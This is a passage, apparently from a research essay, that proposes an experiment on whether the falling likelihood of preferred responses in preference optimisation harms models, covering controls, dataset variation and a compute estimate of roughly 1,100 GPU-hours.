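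The runs would then need to match in other respects, so researchers could compare checkpoints with the same average margin on held-out pairs and the same KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the trained model's own responses. Gupta and colleagues did part of this when they compared AlphaPO with SimPO at similar KL divergences. Each value of c would need its own learning rate and stopping point, and several runs with different random seeds. When testing the models, researchers should correct for answer length and shouldn't show the judge the preferred response.

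Even this design would mix two effects, because keeping up the likelihood of a preferred response also trains the model to imitate it. To separate them, researchers could train control models with the same penalty applied to other answers of equal quality that appear in no preference pair. If those models improved just as much, the benefit would come from imitating good answers, and the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses would matter little. If the penalty helped only when applied to the preferred responses, the case that the fall is harmful would be much stronger.

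The data should vary as well. The preferred responses could be better than the model's own in one dataset and worse in another. If D'Oosterlinck and colleagues are right, the best value of c should be positive for the first and negative for the second. A mathematics dataset could test whether a fall does more harm when few answers are correct. In every run, researchers would also have to sample and grade new answers to see whether the responses that gained probability were better or worse than those that lost it.

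The compute required wouldn't be prohibitive for small models. Afanasyev and Iov report about 30 GPU-hours for each model of 3 or 4 billion parameters. Four values of c, three datasets and three random seeds would take 36 runs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours. The control group would double that, and tuning each setting would add more.
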